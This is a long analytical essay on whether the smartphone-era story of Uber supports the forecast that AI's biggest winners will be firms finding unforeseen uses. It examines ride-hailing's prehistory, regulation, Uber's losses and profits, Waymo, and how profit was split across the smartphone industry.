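# The Uber analogy: whether the winners of a new general technology are the firms that find unforeseen uses for it

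## The analogy and the argument behind it

The Uber analogy is an argument about which companies will profit most from artificial intelligence. Apple began selling the first iPhone in June 2007, and in March 2009 Travis Kalanick and Garrett Camp founded Uber, whose app lets a passenger summon a car. On the usual telling, the phone makers and mobile networks did not have this business in mind when they built the smartphone, and an outsider won by seeing what it could do for taxis. People who apply this history to AI infer that the firms now training the large models may not gain the most from them, and that the great AI companies may not exist yet.

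Investors, founders and writers on the technology industry use the analogy to decide where to put money or effort. They usually give only a pair of dates and a famous name, and leave out the reasoning, which has several steps, some much stronger than others.

### Who argues this way

The two dates come from the opening of Digital Native's *The Mobile Revolution vs. The AI Revolution* (2023), a newsletter essay published ten months after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. It then lists WhatsApp (2009), Instagram (2010), Snap (2011), Tinder (2012) and TikTok (2015), and concludes that applications take time. Its author expected AI's first great ones within another six to twelve months. December 2026 is as long after ChatGPT's release as the summer of 2011 was after the iPhone's, and by then Uber, WhatsApp and Instagram were all in business. Taken literally, the dates imply that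 some of AI's eventual big application companies already exist but are small or little noticed.

*From Ports to Transformations*, an essay Jacob Andreou wrote for the venture capital firm Greylock in about 2024, offers a reason for the delay. Andreou, who led product and growth at Snap before working at Greylock, argues that the first products on a new technology are mostly "ports", which are existing products in a new format, such as Facebook's early mobile app, or "toys", which show off a novelty and then fade. "Transformations" come later. Instagram, Snapchat and Uber, which depended on the phone's camera or GPS, caught on several years after Apple opened its App Store. Andreou expects established firms to win with ports, because they already have the customers, and startups to have the advantage in transformations. He sees transformations as new solutions to old needs, since people told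 their friends what they were up to long before Snapchat.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who started the Google Brain research team, drew a different contrast in a July 2023 Stanford talk that circulates both as *Opportunities in AI* and as *The Transformative Potential and Future of AI*. Ng recalled that soon after the iPhone came out, he paid $1.99 for an app that turned the phone into a flashlight. The app was a good idea but easy to copy, and Apple eventually built the function into the phone's own software. Uber, Airbnb and Tinder ran on the same phones and lasted. Ng told the story again that October, in *Startup Opportunities in AI*. In both talks he compared the flashlight app to Lensa, which redrew its users as astronauts or scientists and whose revenue rose sharply until December 2022 and then fell. His contrast is between businesses that rivals can copy and businesses that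 they can't, and it has little to do with whether anyone foresaw the use. Apple presumably hadn't planned the iPhone as a flashlight either, so an unforeseen use can be popular without making anyone rich for long.

These three examples are now old. Only 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT when Digital Native's essay appeared, but people still reason the same way. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Benedict Evans (2026) expects much of the value in AI to come from "new experiences that haven't been invented yet", and asks why OpenAI should be the company to invent them. This is one step in his longer argument about the model companies, which train large AI models and sell access to them. Advisorpedia's *AI's Uber Moment*, written after OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion, gives the investor's version. It describes the iPhone 3G, the App Store and mobile broadband as the "pipes"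 and Uber as the business that ran through them, and predicts that the next fortunes in AI will go to companies that could not exist without it.

Others reach the same conclusion from the history of the web. John Battelle's *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?* (2025) quotes the venture investor Fred Wilson, who compared today's contest between chatbots to the browser war of the 1990s, in which Microsoft took the browser market from Netscape but Google won the larger prize, search. In *Where Are the "Killer Apps" of AI?* (November 2026), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "the browsers of this era" and the coding agents "plumbing".

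Several of these people have a stake in the answer. Greylock's essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch, Ng runs a studio that builds application startups, and the Advisorpedia article ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a newsletter about which AI "apps" to buy. The argument may still be right, but these interests make its popularity poor evidence for it.

### The terms

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three properties of a *general-purpose technology*. It spreads to most sectors, as the smartphone spread to taxis, banking, photography and dating. It gets better and cheaper for its users over time; the iPhone gained GPS and an app store within about a year of its launch. It also makes further invention easier for its users. Uber's founders, for example, could assume that passengers already carried a connected device that could locate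 them. Ng applies the term to AI by comparing it to electricity, which has too many uses to sum up in one answer.

The smartphone may be a general-purpose technology in its own right, or it may be one episode in the longer history of computing. Digital Native leans toward the second view, treating the internet, mobile and cloud computing as possible "sub-revolutions" within an information age that began with Intel's microprocessor in 1971. The distinction matters for the analogy because a lesson from one episode may not hold for a whole technology.

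A *layer* is one level of the stack from raw infrastructure to the end product. The layers of a smartphone are the chips, the handset with its operating system, the mobile network and, at the top, apps such as Uber. Ng's list for AI runs from hardware through cloud infrastructure and developer tools to applications. A *platform owner*, such as Apple with the iPhone, controls a technology on which other firms build their products. An *application company*, such as Uber, sells a product built on a technology it does not own.

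*Value creation* is the total benefit a technology produces, and *value capture* is the part a given firm keeps as profit. In a hypothetical example, a ride is worth $30 to the passenger and costs the driver $12 in time and fuel and Uber $4 in software, insurance and marketing, so it creates $14 of value. If the passenger pays $20 and the driver receives $15 of that, the passenger gains $10, the driver gains $3 and Uber captures $1. Uber found the use and organised the ride, but $13 of the $14 went to the passenger and driver.

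How much value a firm captures depends a good deal on its bargaining position. In *AI Agents at the App Store Gates*, Michael Parekh (2026) describes Apple's and Google's app stores as the toll gates of the mobile internet, through which discovery, distribution and payments have had to pass for more than fifteen years. A firm can be indispensable without controlling such a gate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has an effective monopoly on the most advanced chips, but Evans points out that this gives it little power over the products built on them, because developers don't write apps for TSMC.

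People who use the analogy often move from a claim about revenue to one about profit. In The Batch (2023), his newsletter, Ng argued that application companies must do even better than their tool suppliers because they need enough revenue to pay them. This is roughly right about revenue, though it leaves out what the toolmakers sell directly to the public, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. The argument doesn't hold for profit, because an application company that pays its suppliers $90 out of $100 in sales has more revenue than they do but may well make less profit.

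### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Uber was an unforeseen use of the smartphone.
2. Firms like Uber were the smartphone's main winners.
3. Earlier general-purpose technologies went the same way: the main winners were firms that found unforeseen uses for them.
4. AI is like those technologies in the respects that matter.

Therefore, AI's main winners will be firms that find unforeseen uses for it.

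Premise 1 depends on what "unforeseen" means. Here, an *unforeseen use* is one that neither the technology's makers nor the leading firms in the affected market were planning for when the technology appeared. For Uber, the relevant firms are the phone makers, mobile networks and taxi companies of 2007. This definition is more useful than requiring that nobody had imagined the use, which would rule out almost everything because someone usually has.

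The phrase "main winners" in premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean the firms with the largest profits, the firms whose early investors multiplied their money most, or the firms that changed daily life most. Uber does better on some of these measures than on others. The argument is meant to guide investors, so the relevant measures are profit and investment returns. These can differ, because a very profitable firm may have been expensive to buy into all along.

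O'Reilly supports premise 3 with the examples of the personal computer and the web. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston produced in 1979, gave people a reason to buy an Apple II, and Amazon and Google later gave people a reason to use the internet. The Advisorpedia article uses Cisco, which made the internet's equipment and was briefly the world's most valuable company, before Google, Amazon and Netflix built larger fortunes on cheap bandwidth. These cases are real, but people picked them out afterwards because an application company had done well. A fair test would also have to count the technologies where the maker or an established firm kept the profit.

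AI itself is an awkward case for the argument. In a talk before 2025, a speaker at the venture firm a16z noted that Meta, Google and Netflix had already added a great deal of market value by using AI, and asked why new companies had not displaced them, as new companies had displaced established ones with the microchip, the internet and mobile. The speaker answered that AI had been capable enough but the economics had not worked for startups. If so, the gains from one wave of AI had already gone to established firms, and anyone making the argument has to explain why the next wave should be different.

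Premise 4 is the hardest to state precisely because it is unclear which technology AI should be compared to. Evans and Torenberg (2025), in *AI Eats the World*, discuss whether AI is another platform shift, like mobile, or something closer to electricity. Digital Native opens with the iPhone and Uber but rejects the comparison a few paragraphs later, arguing that mobile mostly changed how products reach people, whereas AI is a more basic change in what computers do.

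In most versions of the analogy, ChatGPT is the new iPhone, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks AI is at an earlier stage. 9to5Mac reports that he compared the present to the smartphones that came before Apple's, such as the Palm Treo he owned around 2003, and said "we have not had the iPhone moment". If Altman is right, the next great winner could be another platform owner, and AI's Uber would come after that. The forecast therefore depends on which point in smartphone history corresponds to the present.

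Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is only probable, because it extends a pattern from a handful of cases to a new one. It is also about a kind of firm rather than a particular company. Most firms that look for unforeseen uses may fail while the few that succeed still take the largest profits, so an investor could accept the argument and not know which company to back.

### Three claims in one conclusion

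The conclusion runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

- **Users over makers.** Those who use a technology gain more from it than those who make it.
- **Late over early.** Firms that enter after others have already sold the product beat the firms that came first.
- **Unforeseen over foreseen.** The largest gains come from uses that the makers and the leading firms were not planning for.

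Different versions of the analogy depend on different claims. The Advisorpedia article and most of what Ng says depend only on the first, while Evans's version depends on the third. Digital Native's dates show that Uber came after the iPhone, but so did every iPhone app. The dates don't support the second claim because they don't show whether Uber was late among firms selling rides by phone.

The first claim, that users gain more than makers, is also ambiguous, because it could be about users as a group or about the single biggest winner. People who cite Uber usually mean the biggest winner. Evans discusses Bill Gates's remark that a platform creates more value for its partners than for itself. If a platform owner keeps a fifth of the profit and a thousand application companies divide the rest, the partners together earn four times as much as the owner, but the owner can still earn more than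 any one of them.

Apple's success shows how independent the three claims are of one another. Apple made the platform, so its success is evidence against the claim that firms that use a technology do better than those that make it. According to Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*, Apple took "a bit under all of the total profits" in smartphones. Digital Native's own figures also show how much Apple earned. In the year before the essay, it had sales of $394 billion at a 25 percent profit margin, or about $98 billion in profit from all its products, while Uber's total stock-market value was $95 billion.

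Apple fits the analogy well on timing. Arturo Hernandez (2026), in *Everyone's Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting*, recalls that Palm and BlackBerry dominated the market when Apple sold no phones, and that both later disappeared from it. The third claim again fits Apple badly. Palm and BlackBerry were already selling pocket devices that combined calls, email and a calendar, so the iPhone at its launch was largely a better product for uses that the leading firms knew well.

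A person can accept one of the claims and reject the others, and the advice changes with the claim. Someone who believes only that firms using a technology do better than firms making it might buy shares in an old software company that adds AI to its products. Someone who believes only that the winners find unforeseen uses has no reason to rule out OpenAI or Google as the firm that finds the next one. Someone who believes only that late entrants beat early ones could accept a forecast that would disappoint most admirers of Uber. Hernandez compares today's AI firms to BlackBerry and predicts that the large technology companies will arrive late and absorb what those firms started.

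## Whether Uber was an unforeseen use of the smartphone

The first premise of the analogy treats Uber as one idea, a car that comes when you tap your phone. The business in fact combined several ideas, and people had foreseen some of them far better than others. It also matters whose foresight is in question. Someone who calls Uber unforeseen could mean any of four things:

- **Unforeseen by anyone.** Nobody had described the use before Uber's founders did.
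- **Unforeseen by the phone's makers.** Apple, Google and the mobile networks did not have it in mind.
- **Unforeseen by taxi firms.** The companies with the most to lose did not see it coming.
- **Foreseen but thought illegal or unprofitable.** People had described the use, and firms that could have tried it held back because they expected to break the law or lose money.

Premise 1 requires both the second and third senses to apply. The fourth is easy to overlook because, years later, a use that everyone rejected can look much like one that nobody thought of.

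### From the iPhone to the first black cars

When the iPhone went on sale on 29 June 2007, nobody could have sold an app like Uber's for it. Apple offered outside developers only web applications, which could place a call or show a location in Google Maps (*iPhone to Support Third-Party Web 2.0 Applications*, 2007). The App Store opened on 10 July 2008 with more than 500 apps. The iPhone 3G followed a day later with built-in GPS, which Apple advertised "for expanded location-based mobile services" (*iPhone 3G on Sale Tomorrow*, 2008). Apple and its partners talked about games, news, auctions, and finding friends or hotels nearby, but did not mention ordering a car.

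Uber's founders were working on their plan by the end of that year. The company's first pitch deck, which Garrett Camp published in 2017 (Axios, 2017) and panphilov (2017) posted as *Uber Pitch Deck*, records that they applied for an iPhone developer licence on 28 November 2008. The deck proposes a members-only service with Mercedes sedans and professional drivers. In the founders' best case, UberCab would lead the market with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. In their worst case, it would remain a service with ten cars and 100 clients in San Francisco. They listed cheaper cars such as the Toyota Prius as a later improvement, but the slides contain no plan for ordinary people to drive passengers in their own cars.

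Kalanick and Camp tested UberCab, as the company was then called, with three cars in New York in January 2010 and launched it in San Francisco that July, according to EBSCO's *Uber (company)*. Ryan Graves, the first employee, told Fortune (2015) that Camp's prototype had not worked very well. The company hired an outside firm to rebuild it. The first paying passengers rode in licensed black cars, and the service that made Uber famous came almost three years later.

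### Summoning a car and watching it come

People had worked out how a computer could send a car on request long before they carried smartphones. In July 1994 the physicist Arno Penzias applied for a patent on coordinating "substantially on-demand" transport in shared vehicles. The patent belonged to Lucent, a maker of telephone-network equipment, which suggests that at least one company in the phone business had the outline of the idea thirteen years before the iPhone.

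A later patent comes much closer to Uber. *System and method for determining an efficient transportation route*, which Paul filed in 2000, describes a service in which a passenger uses a wireless device to request a ride, and GPS in the device gives her position. A server chooses a pickup point and ranks the available drivers by location, traffic, price and other factors. It offers the job to the first driver and, if that driver declines, to the next. The passenger receives updates as the car approaches. At the end of the trip the system charges her credit card and pays the driver a share, and she can rate the driver.

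Sunil Paul, a former America Online manager, told O'Reilly in *There Isn't Just One Future* that he tried to start a company around this service in 1999, but concluded after about two months that the technology wasn't ready and demand was thin. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016) adds that he could not raise the money, and that mobile-phone systems of the period took about 45 minutes to respond. This lends some support to Digital Native's claim that Uber could not have existed before smartphones. But it shows only that the service had to wait for better phones, since Paul had already imagined it without them.

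Google had thought about the problem too. KMWorld describes a Google patent application, published in 2006, for a staff shuttle service in which an employee sends a text message, the system finds the closest shuttle, and a reply gives the pickup time and place. In August 2008, before any Android phone was on sale, the Android Developers Blog's *Presenting the Winners of the Android Developer Challenge I* (2008) announced prizes for apps written for Google's new phone software. *Android Challenge winners push location awareness* (Brown, 2008) lists the winners, chosen from 1,788 entries. One of the ten top prizes, worth $275,000 each, went to Cab4me, which let a user call a cab to a point on a map without knowing the address or the cab company's number. Piggyback, an app for arranging carpools in real time, won $100,000.

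At about the same time, Matt Cutts, an engineer at Google, offered the idea to anyone who wanted it. His *Idea for an Android/iPhone app* proposed an app that would find the closest cab, call it and show it approaching on a map. One reader replied that he had had a similar idea while living in Manhattan, where car services are not allowed to stop for people who hail them in the street. He reasoned that if a passenger signalled by phone, the driver could pick them up legally because they had called for the car. UberCab's founders made the same legal argument in their pitch deck.

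Taxi firms were ahead of both of them. RideCharge (2008), which handled bookings and payments for taxi fleets, announced in August 2008 that travellers could order a cab from a BlackBerry in major American cities. The order went straight into the fleet's dispatch computer, and the passenger received GPS messages showing how far away the car was and could pay by phone. RideCharge brought the service to the iPhone as Taxi Magic that December. About three weeks after Uber's founders applied for their developer licence, siliconindia's *Now taxi available @ push of iPhone button* (2008) reported that it worked in more than 25 cities, including San Francisco. Digital Transactions dates a "soft launch" of the service to 2007, the year the iPhone was released.

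The Los Angeles Times' *Taxicab confessions of an iPhone user* (2009) describes how a reporter stranded at Union Station in Los Angeles tried out Taxi Magic in March 2009, the month Uber's founders set up UberCab. This contradicts O'Reilly's claims that summoning a car on demand lay "unexplored" when Camp and Kalanick conceived of Uber, and that taxi companies had used their connections only for card readers and advertising screens.

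Flores Dewey and Rayle argue that Taxi Magic did not become Uber because each app covered too few taxis. A taxi in San Francisco needed a medallion, a city permit in limited supply, and taxis were scarce long before smartphones. In a test for a 2001 report, callers rang for a cab 588 times and only 237 cabs came. An app made ordering easier but did not add taxis. Luxor Cab, which offered Taxi Magic in the city, was losing 50,000 orders a month because it had no car to send, according to one of its managers.

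### Prices that change

Variable pricing has an equally long history. In Paul's patent, drivers could set their own prices, passengers could name what they were willing to pay, and the system could auction drivers to the highest bidders. In 2008, UberCab's founders had a simpler version in mind, which would charge more for a car wanted immediately than for one booked for the next afternoon. Uber became known for raising fares when many people want cars at once, which is closer to Paul's auction.

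Taxi firms had little reason to plan for either, because cities regulated their fares. California left limousine fares to the market, on the theory that customers who book ahead can compare prices. Because Uber started with limousines, it could set its own prices, which a taxi company with the same software could not have done.

### Drivers without licences

People paid ordinary motorists for rides long before the smartphone. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2017), which draws on interviews with 27 regulators, politicians, company leaders and taxi representatives, traces the practice to the jitneys of the early twentieth century, private cars whose owners carried passengers for money. American cities had outlawed the practice by the 1930s. Governments later promoted carpooling, but drivers could not make a profit from it.

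The idea also reached the iPhone early. In September 2008 the Dublin firm Mapflow demonstrated Avego, an app that let motorists offer empty seats to passengers going the same way. According to The Auto Channel's *iPhone Hits the Road with Avego's Shared Transport Application* (2008), the phone's GPS located the car, and driver and passenger rated each other. *The iPhone Goes for a Ride* (Needle, 2008) reported that Mapflow set the price by distance, gave the driver most of it and kept a small cut. This payment scheme is much like Uber's, but Avego's drivers were making the trip anyway and were mainly recovering costs. VentureBeat liked the idea but doubted that it would work for short trips within a city, where a driver would earn only a little petrol money. That doubt was reasonable for drivers already on their way somewhere, but it did not apply to people who would drive all evening for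 a living, which the law did not allow.

In 2012 two companies, Lyft and Sidecar, went ahead regardless with services whose drivers used their own cars and had no taxi or limousine licence. Lyft's founders, Logan Green and John Zimmer, had run Zimride, a carpooling service for universities and employers, since 2007. Green took the idea from informal jitneys he had seen in Africa, and he wanted a network in which anyone could be a driver. Paul had returned to his old idea and co-founded Sidecar in 2011.

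O'Reilly, like most people who tell the story, says that Uber responded with UberX. It did, but in two steps that this account combines. The first UberX cars, in 2012, were Priuses with licensed drivers, which fits the plan for cheaper vehicles in the 2008 deck. In a policy paper of April 2013, Uber (2013) called Lyft's and Sidecar's approach "quite aggressive" and complained of one-sided competition in which it had not taken part. According to a fuller copy of the paper, Uber had stayed out because drivers risked fines or criminal charges. Uber had an interest in looking law-abiding. Its account is still credible, because the paper also announced that Uber was about to do what its rivals were doing, and The Next Web's *Uber stands up to resistant ridesharing regulators* (2013) reported this the same day as a new move against those rivals.

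The change removed the limit that had held back Taxi Magic. Any adult with a suitable car and a clean record could now become a driver. Flores Dewey and Rayle cite a study that Uber commissioned, in which the number of its American drivers more than doubled every six months between 2012 and 2014, to over 160,000. They say that UberX cars made up the vast majority of its vehicles. In most of its markets, Uber's growth depended on these private drivers, though in some places it could grow large with licensed cars. In March 2015 it had 14,088 black cars in New York, slightly more than the city's yellow cabs.

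### Starting before the regulators agreed

UberCab first tried to stay within the rules. Its founders argued that its cars needed no medallions because members ordered them by phone rather than hailing them in the street. San Francisco rejected this argument within months and ordered the company to stop, as Quartz's *Uber's stunning journey to a $90 billion IPO changed transportation forever* recounts. Lyft and Sidecar took a larger risk and kept operating after regulators ruled their services illegal and sent cease-and-desist orders.

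In its policy paper, Uber said its rivals were betting that regulators would not manage to stop them before they had too many satisfied customers. Uber then let Lyft and Sidecar test the law first. Under the rule it adopted, if a competitor ran such a service in a city for 30 days and the authorities took no direct action against the drivers, Uber would treat this as "tacit approval" and enter.

Taxi firms had foreseen part of this. They had fought for years with limousine drivers who poached their customers outside hotels, and Flores Dewey and Rayle say that fear of this competition, which the firms regarded as illegal, was one reason they commissioned apps. It was much harder to predict that the authorities would fail to enforce the ban, and even someone who had predicted every feature of the phone in 2007 could not have known it. Flores Dewey and Rayle attribute this failure largely to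 two officials. Ed Lee, the mayor, shielded the ride-hailing companies from local regulators, and Michael Peevey, the president of the California Public Utilities Commission, led the agency in writing a new legal category for them, which it adopted in late 2013. As late as that May, *Ridesharing Applications*, a guide for regulators by the transport lawyer Matthew Daus, still treated it as an open question whether the business was illegal "hitchhiking-for-hire".

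### Which sense of "unforeseen" fits

Every important part of Uber's business had been foreseen by someone, except that regulators would tolerate it. Apple may not have foreseen this use of its phone, although a press release is weak evidence of what a company had considered. Google had foreseen at least calling a cab and arranging a carpool, since it paid prizes for both. Taxi firms had foreseen the service Uber launched in 2010, since taxi fleets were already taking orders by smartphone.

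By contrast, nothing suggests that phone makers or taxi firms were planning a private-driver service in 2007, so premise 1 is true of the part of Uber that mattered most. But the idea was familiar, and the firms best placed to try it, including Uber itself until 2013, believed it was illegal. The analogy leaves this reason out. Uber therefore best fits the fourth sense, a use that was foreseen but thought illegal or unprofitable.

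If Uber is typical, the idea for the next Uber may already be in an old patent or a failed product, and a forecaster should look for ideas whose obstacles are about to disappear. The popular account, in which nobody has had the idea yet, gives an investor nothing to search for. Picking the right idea is still hard, because most ideas that people reject as illegal or unprofitable probably deserve it, and Avego had much of the right idea in 2008 without becoming Uber.

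It is also hard to draw a simple lesson from Uber's timing. Uber was early to the smartphone, since it was founded less than two years after the iPhone came out and had a working service two years after the App Store opened. But it was late to ordering cars by phone, launching about a year and a half after Taxi Magic's iPhone app. It grew large by using private drivers, an idea it copied from two smaller rivals that had taken the legal risk.

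Sidecar was first, and Paul had described the service twelve years before he launched it, but the company closed at the end of 2015. O'Reilly's explanation is that by the time Sidecar went to investors, Uber and Lyft had already raised too much money for it to compete. In Flores Dewey and Rayle's figures, Uber had raised $6.9 billion, Lyft $1 billion and Sidecar $35 million. Sidecar's weak funding may have been partly a result of its small size as well as a cause of it, but having almost two hundred times as much capital allowed Uber to overcome its later start.

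## Who made money from the smartphone

The analogy's second premise is that firms like Uber were the smartphone's main winners. There are at least four ways to measure this, and they rank different firms first. *Cumulative profit* is everything a firm has earned since it began, minus its losses. *Market value* is the total price of its shares today, which depends mostly on the profits investors expect later. *Return to investors* compares what shareholders got with what they paid. *Share of total benefit* is the fraction of the value created by a firm's product that the firm captures.

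Uber does very well on only one of these measures, return to investors, and only for the people who got in early.

### Uber's losses and profits

Uber needed a lot of investment before it made a profit. In the prospectus for its 2019 stock-market listing, it reported about $14 billion of preferred stock held by private investors and operating losses of $3.0 billion in 2016, $4.1 billion in 2017 and $3.0 billion in 2018. It recorded a net profit of about $1 billion for 2018, but only because it had exchanged its businesses in Russia and South-East Asia for stakes in local rivals. By the end of that year, its total losses, less its profits, came to $7.9 billion.

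Uber raised another $8.1 billion when it went public in May 2019 at $45 a share. From 2019 to 2022 it lost a further $19 billion on its operations, partly because fewer people took rides during the pandemic. It made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, fourteen years after its founding. It made about that much in the third quarter of 2024 alone, according to TTNews' *Uber Shares Slump on Muted Bookings in US Rides Business*.

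Uber's latest results are better again. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) gives operating income of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Customers paid $59.8 billion for rides and deliveries before tips, and Uber kept a little over two cents of each dollar as operating profit. At this pace, Uber would need about five years of profit to cover its operating losses from 2016 to 2022.

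Uber's net income is a poor guide to how its business is doing. In the third quarter of 2025 it was $6.6 billion, but Reuters (2025) attributed $4.9 billion of that to a tax item. A year later it was $512 million, after Uber wrote down its holdings in other companies by $476 million.

Uber's shares traded at $71.26 on the afternoon of 4 November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day*, 2026), down from a close of $99.72 a year earlier. With about two billion shares, the company was worth roughly $145 billion.

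An investor's return on Uber depended almost entirely on when they bought. The venture capital firm Benchmark invested around $10 million in 2011, and at the listing price its stake was worth more than $6 billion. Someone who bought at the listing was up 58 percent by November 2026, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 165 percent over the same seven and a half years.

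### The people who expected Uber to fail

Many informed people thought Uber would never be worth what investors were paying. In June 2014 the finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued it at $5.9 billion, just after investors had valued it at $17 billion. He assumed it would win about a tenth of the existing taxi market. Bill Gurley, the Benchmark partner on Uber's board, replied that cheaper and easier rides would make the market much larger, which they did.

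Hubert Horan, a transport consultant, argued in a long series of articles from 2016 that Uber was no more efficient than the taxi firms it undercut, and that it grew only because investors paid part of every fare. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Rashomon-AI*, recalls thinking it "highly likely Uber would be a bust". He now says he was wrong, because investors subsidised rides and regulators looked away for long enough for the company to become entrenched.

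A reader replied that DeLong had conceded too much. The reader put Uber's losses at $33 billion over its first fourteen years, which matches the accumulated deficit in Uber's accounts at the end of 2022. He attributed its later profits to market power. In his view, Uber raised prices, cut service, fought labour protections for drivers and began setting fares individually for each person, and a competitive market would have prevented this.

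Uber survived, which the sceptics had not expected, but survival cost as much as they had predicted. Market power probably doesn't explain the whole recovery, since Lyft still competes with Uber in the United States and delivery has grown a great deal. But if market power explains much of the recovery, Uber's profit comes more from outspending rivals that had found the same use for the smartphone than from finding that use.

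### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, also threatens Uber's profits. Its parent company, Alphabet, owns Google and therefore Android, the operating system on most phones other than iPhones. So the owner of one of the two smartphone platforms may take some of Uber's ride-hailing business.

The two companies have been partners as well as rivals. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers could book a Waymo only through Uber. In July 2026 Waymo gave notice that it would launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than four percent on the news, to below $66 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies* (Huang, 2026) reports that Waymo is considering leaving the partnership altogether when the contract expires, probably in May 2028. Uber said the change frees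 it to bring other driverless companies into those cities (TTNews, *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*).

Waymo wants to deal with passengers itself. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Bloomberg that booking through Uber was "a little bit of a crapshoot" because a passenger might or might not get a Waymo (Slashdot, *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*, 2026). Waymo then had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and was providing more than 500,000 trips a week, about half the million a week that Mawakana had promised by the end of 2026 (Technology Magazine, *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*).

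Uber is still much larger than Waymo. Its 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, including deliveries, come to about 315 million a week, or about 600 times as many as Waymo's. Yet investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in early 2026, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. That is not far below Uber's current value. The investors are betting that owners of driverless cars won't need much help finding passengers.

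The Morningstar analyst Martin Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, sees a subtler danger, which is that Uber may have to finance a fleet of driverless cars itself. This becomes more likely as Waymo enters more cities alone. Uber has been able to grow without buying cars because its drivers bring their own. It expects 700 driverless cars on its platform by the end of 2026, and Szumski would like other companies to keep owning them. Delivery gives Uber some protection, because delivery bookings are now within $1 billion of ride bookings and driverless cars can't yet carry food to a customer's door.

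### What the other layers earned

The table compares Uber with five companies from other parts of the smartphone business, using their annual reports and share prices. It stops at 2024 because AI has increasingly affected cloud profits and share prices since then. The last column adjusts for share splits and leaves out dividends.

| Company | Part of the smartphone business | Operating profit, 2024 | Market value, end of 2024 | Share price, end of 2024, as a multiple of June 2007 |
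|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Handset and operating system | $123 billion | $3.8 trillion | 57 |
| Alphabet | Operating system, search, advertising | $112 billion | $2.3 trillion | 14 |
| Meta | Applications | $69 billion | $1.5 trillion | 15 (since its 2012 listing) |
| Amazon | Cloud | $40 billion (cloud only) | $2.3 trillion (whole company) | 64 (whole company) |
| Verizon | Mobile network | $29 billion | $170 billion | 1 |
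| Uber | Application | $2.8 billion | $130 billion | 1.3 (since its 2019 listing) |

Apple made the most profit by any measure. Its net income from 2008 to 2025 totaled nearly $1 trillion, and the iPhone brought in about half of its sales for most of that time. It sold only about a fifth of the world's smartphones.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, names Apple and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as the defining companies of the smartphone era, which he dates from the iPhone to ChatGPT. He argues that the phone and the cloud were two halves of one change, because the cloud kept programs and data where any device could reach them and the phone let people reach them from anywhere. AWS started in 2006, ten months before Apple unveiled the iPhone. Because it was first, it became the usual choice for companies building apps.

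AWS's profit partly supports Thompson. It earned more than half of Amazon's operating profit in 2024, though much of this came from banks, retailers and government agencies that would have rented computers anyway. But Thompson treats the firms that define an era as its winners, writing of "the definers — and thus winners". On profit alone, Google has a better claim than AWS to second place. Android earns Google little directly, but it brings people to Google's search engine, where Google sells advertising. Google also pays to reach iPhone users. Evidence in the American government's antitrust case showed that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, which is about seven times Uber's operating profit in 2024.

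Making phones did not guarantee a profit, however. In 2007 Nokia was selling more than two and a half times as many phones as Samsung, so it would have been a sensible choice for an investor who wanted to own a smartphone maker. Thompson blames Nokia's failure on pride, because it insisted on its own operating system when it could have used Android and relied on its factories and distribution. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 for about $7 billion and wrote off more than that the following year. Apple earned a great deal from making phones, but the average maker did badly.

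Mobile networks are the usual example of a layer that lost out. In his May 2026 slides, Evans compares the growth of mobile data traffic with an index of telecom shares. He concludes that mobile networks are a trillion-dollar industry but "all the use-cases and value ...". He thinks the same may happen to AI models.

Verizon shows that this is only partly right, because a company can make large profits from a technology while its shareholders do poorly. Its operating profit in 2024 was ten times Uber's, but its share price was about the same as in June 2007. Over those seventeen years its shareholders gained only their dividends, which roughly equalled what they had paid for their shares. Verizon could not charge much more for carrying more traffic, because its rivals sold nearly the same service, and it had to keep spending just to carry that traffic. In a single auction in 2021 it bid about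 $45 billion for radio spectrum.

Meta is the best evidence in the table that applications won. When it went public in 2012, as Facebook, it warned investors that it earned no meaningful revenue from its mobile apps. By 2019 more than 90 percent of its advertising revenue came from phones, and its net income from 2012 to 2024 was about $270 billion. But Facebook already had hundreds of millions of users on the web, and on the phone it kept showing people their friends' posts with advertisements in between. It also bought two of the young companies on Digital Native's list, Instagram for $1 billion and WhatsApp for about $19 billion.

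### What riders gained

None of these figures measures what the smartphone was worth to the people who used it, but there is an unusually good estimate for Uber. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016), Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn, Jonathan Hall, Steven Levitt and Robert Metcalfe estimated *consumer surplus*, the difference between what passengers paid and the most they would have paid.

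The difficulty is that a company normally sees only whether a customer accepts the price it offers, and prices tend to rise when people want the product more. Cohen and his co-authors got around this by using the way Uber rounded its surge multiplier, which raises fares when cars are scarce. Uber's software calculated a precise multiplier and then rounded it to one decimal place, so a passenger at 1.249 saw 1.2 times the normal fare, while a passenger at 1.251 saw 1.3. Conditions on either side of the cutoff were practically identical, so any difference in how often passengers booked had to come from the price.

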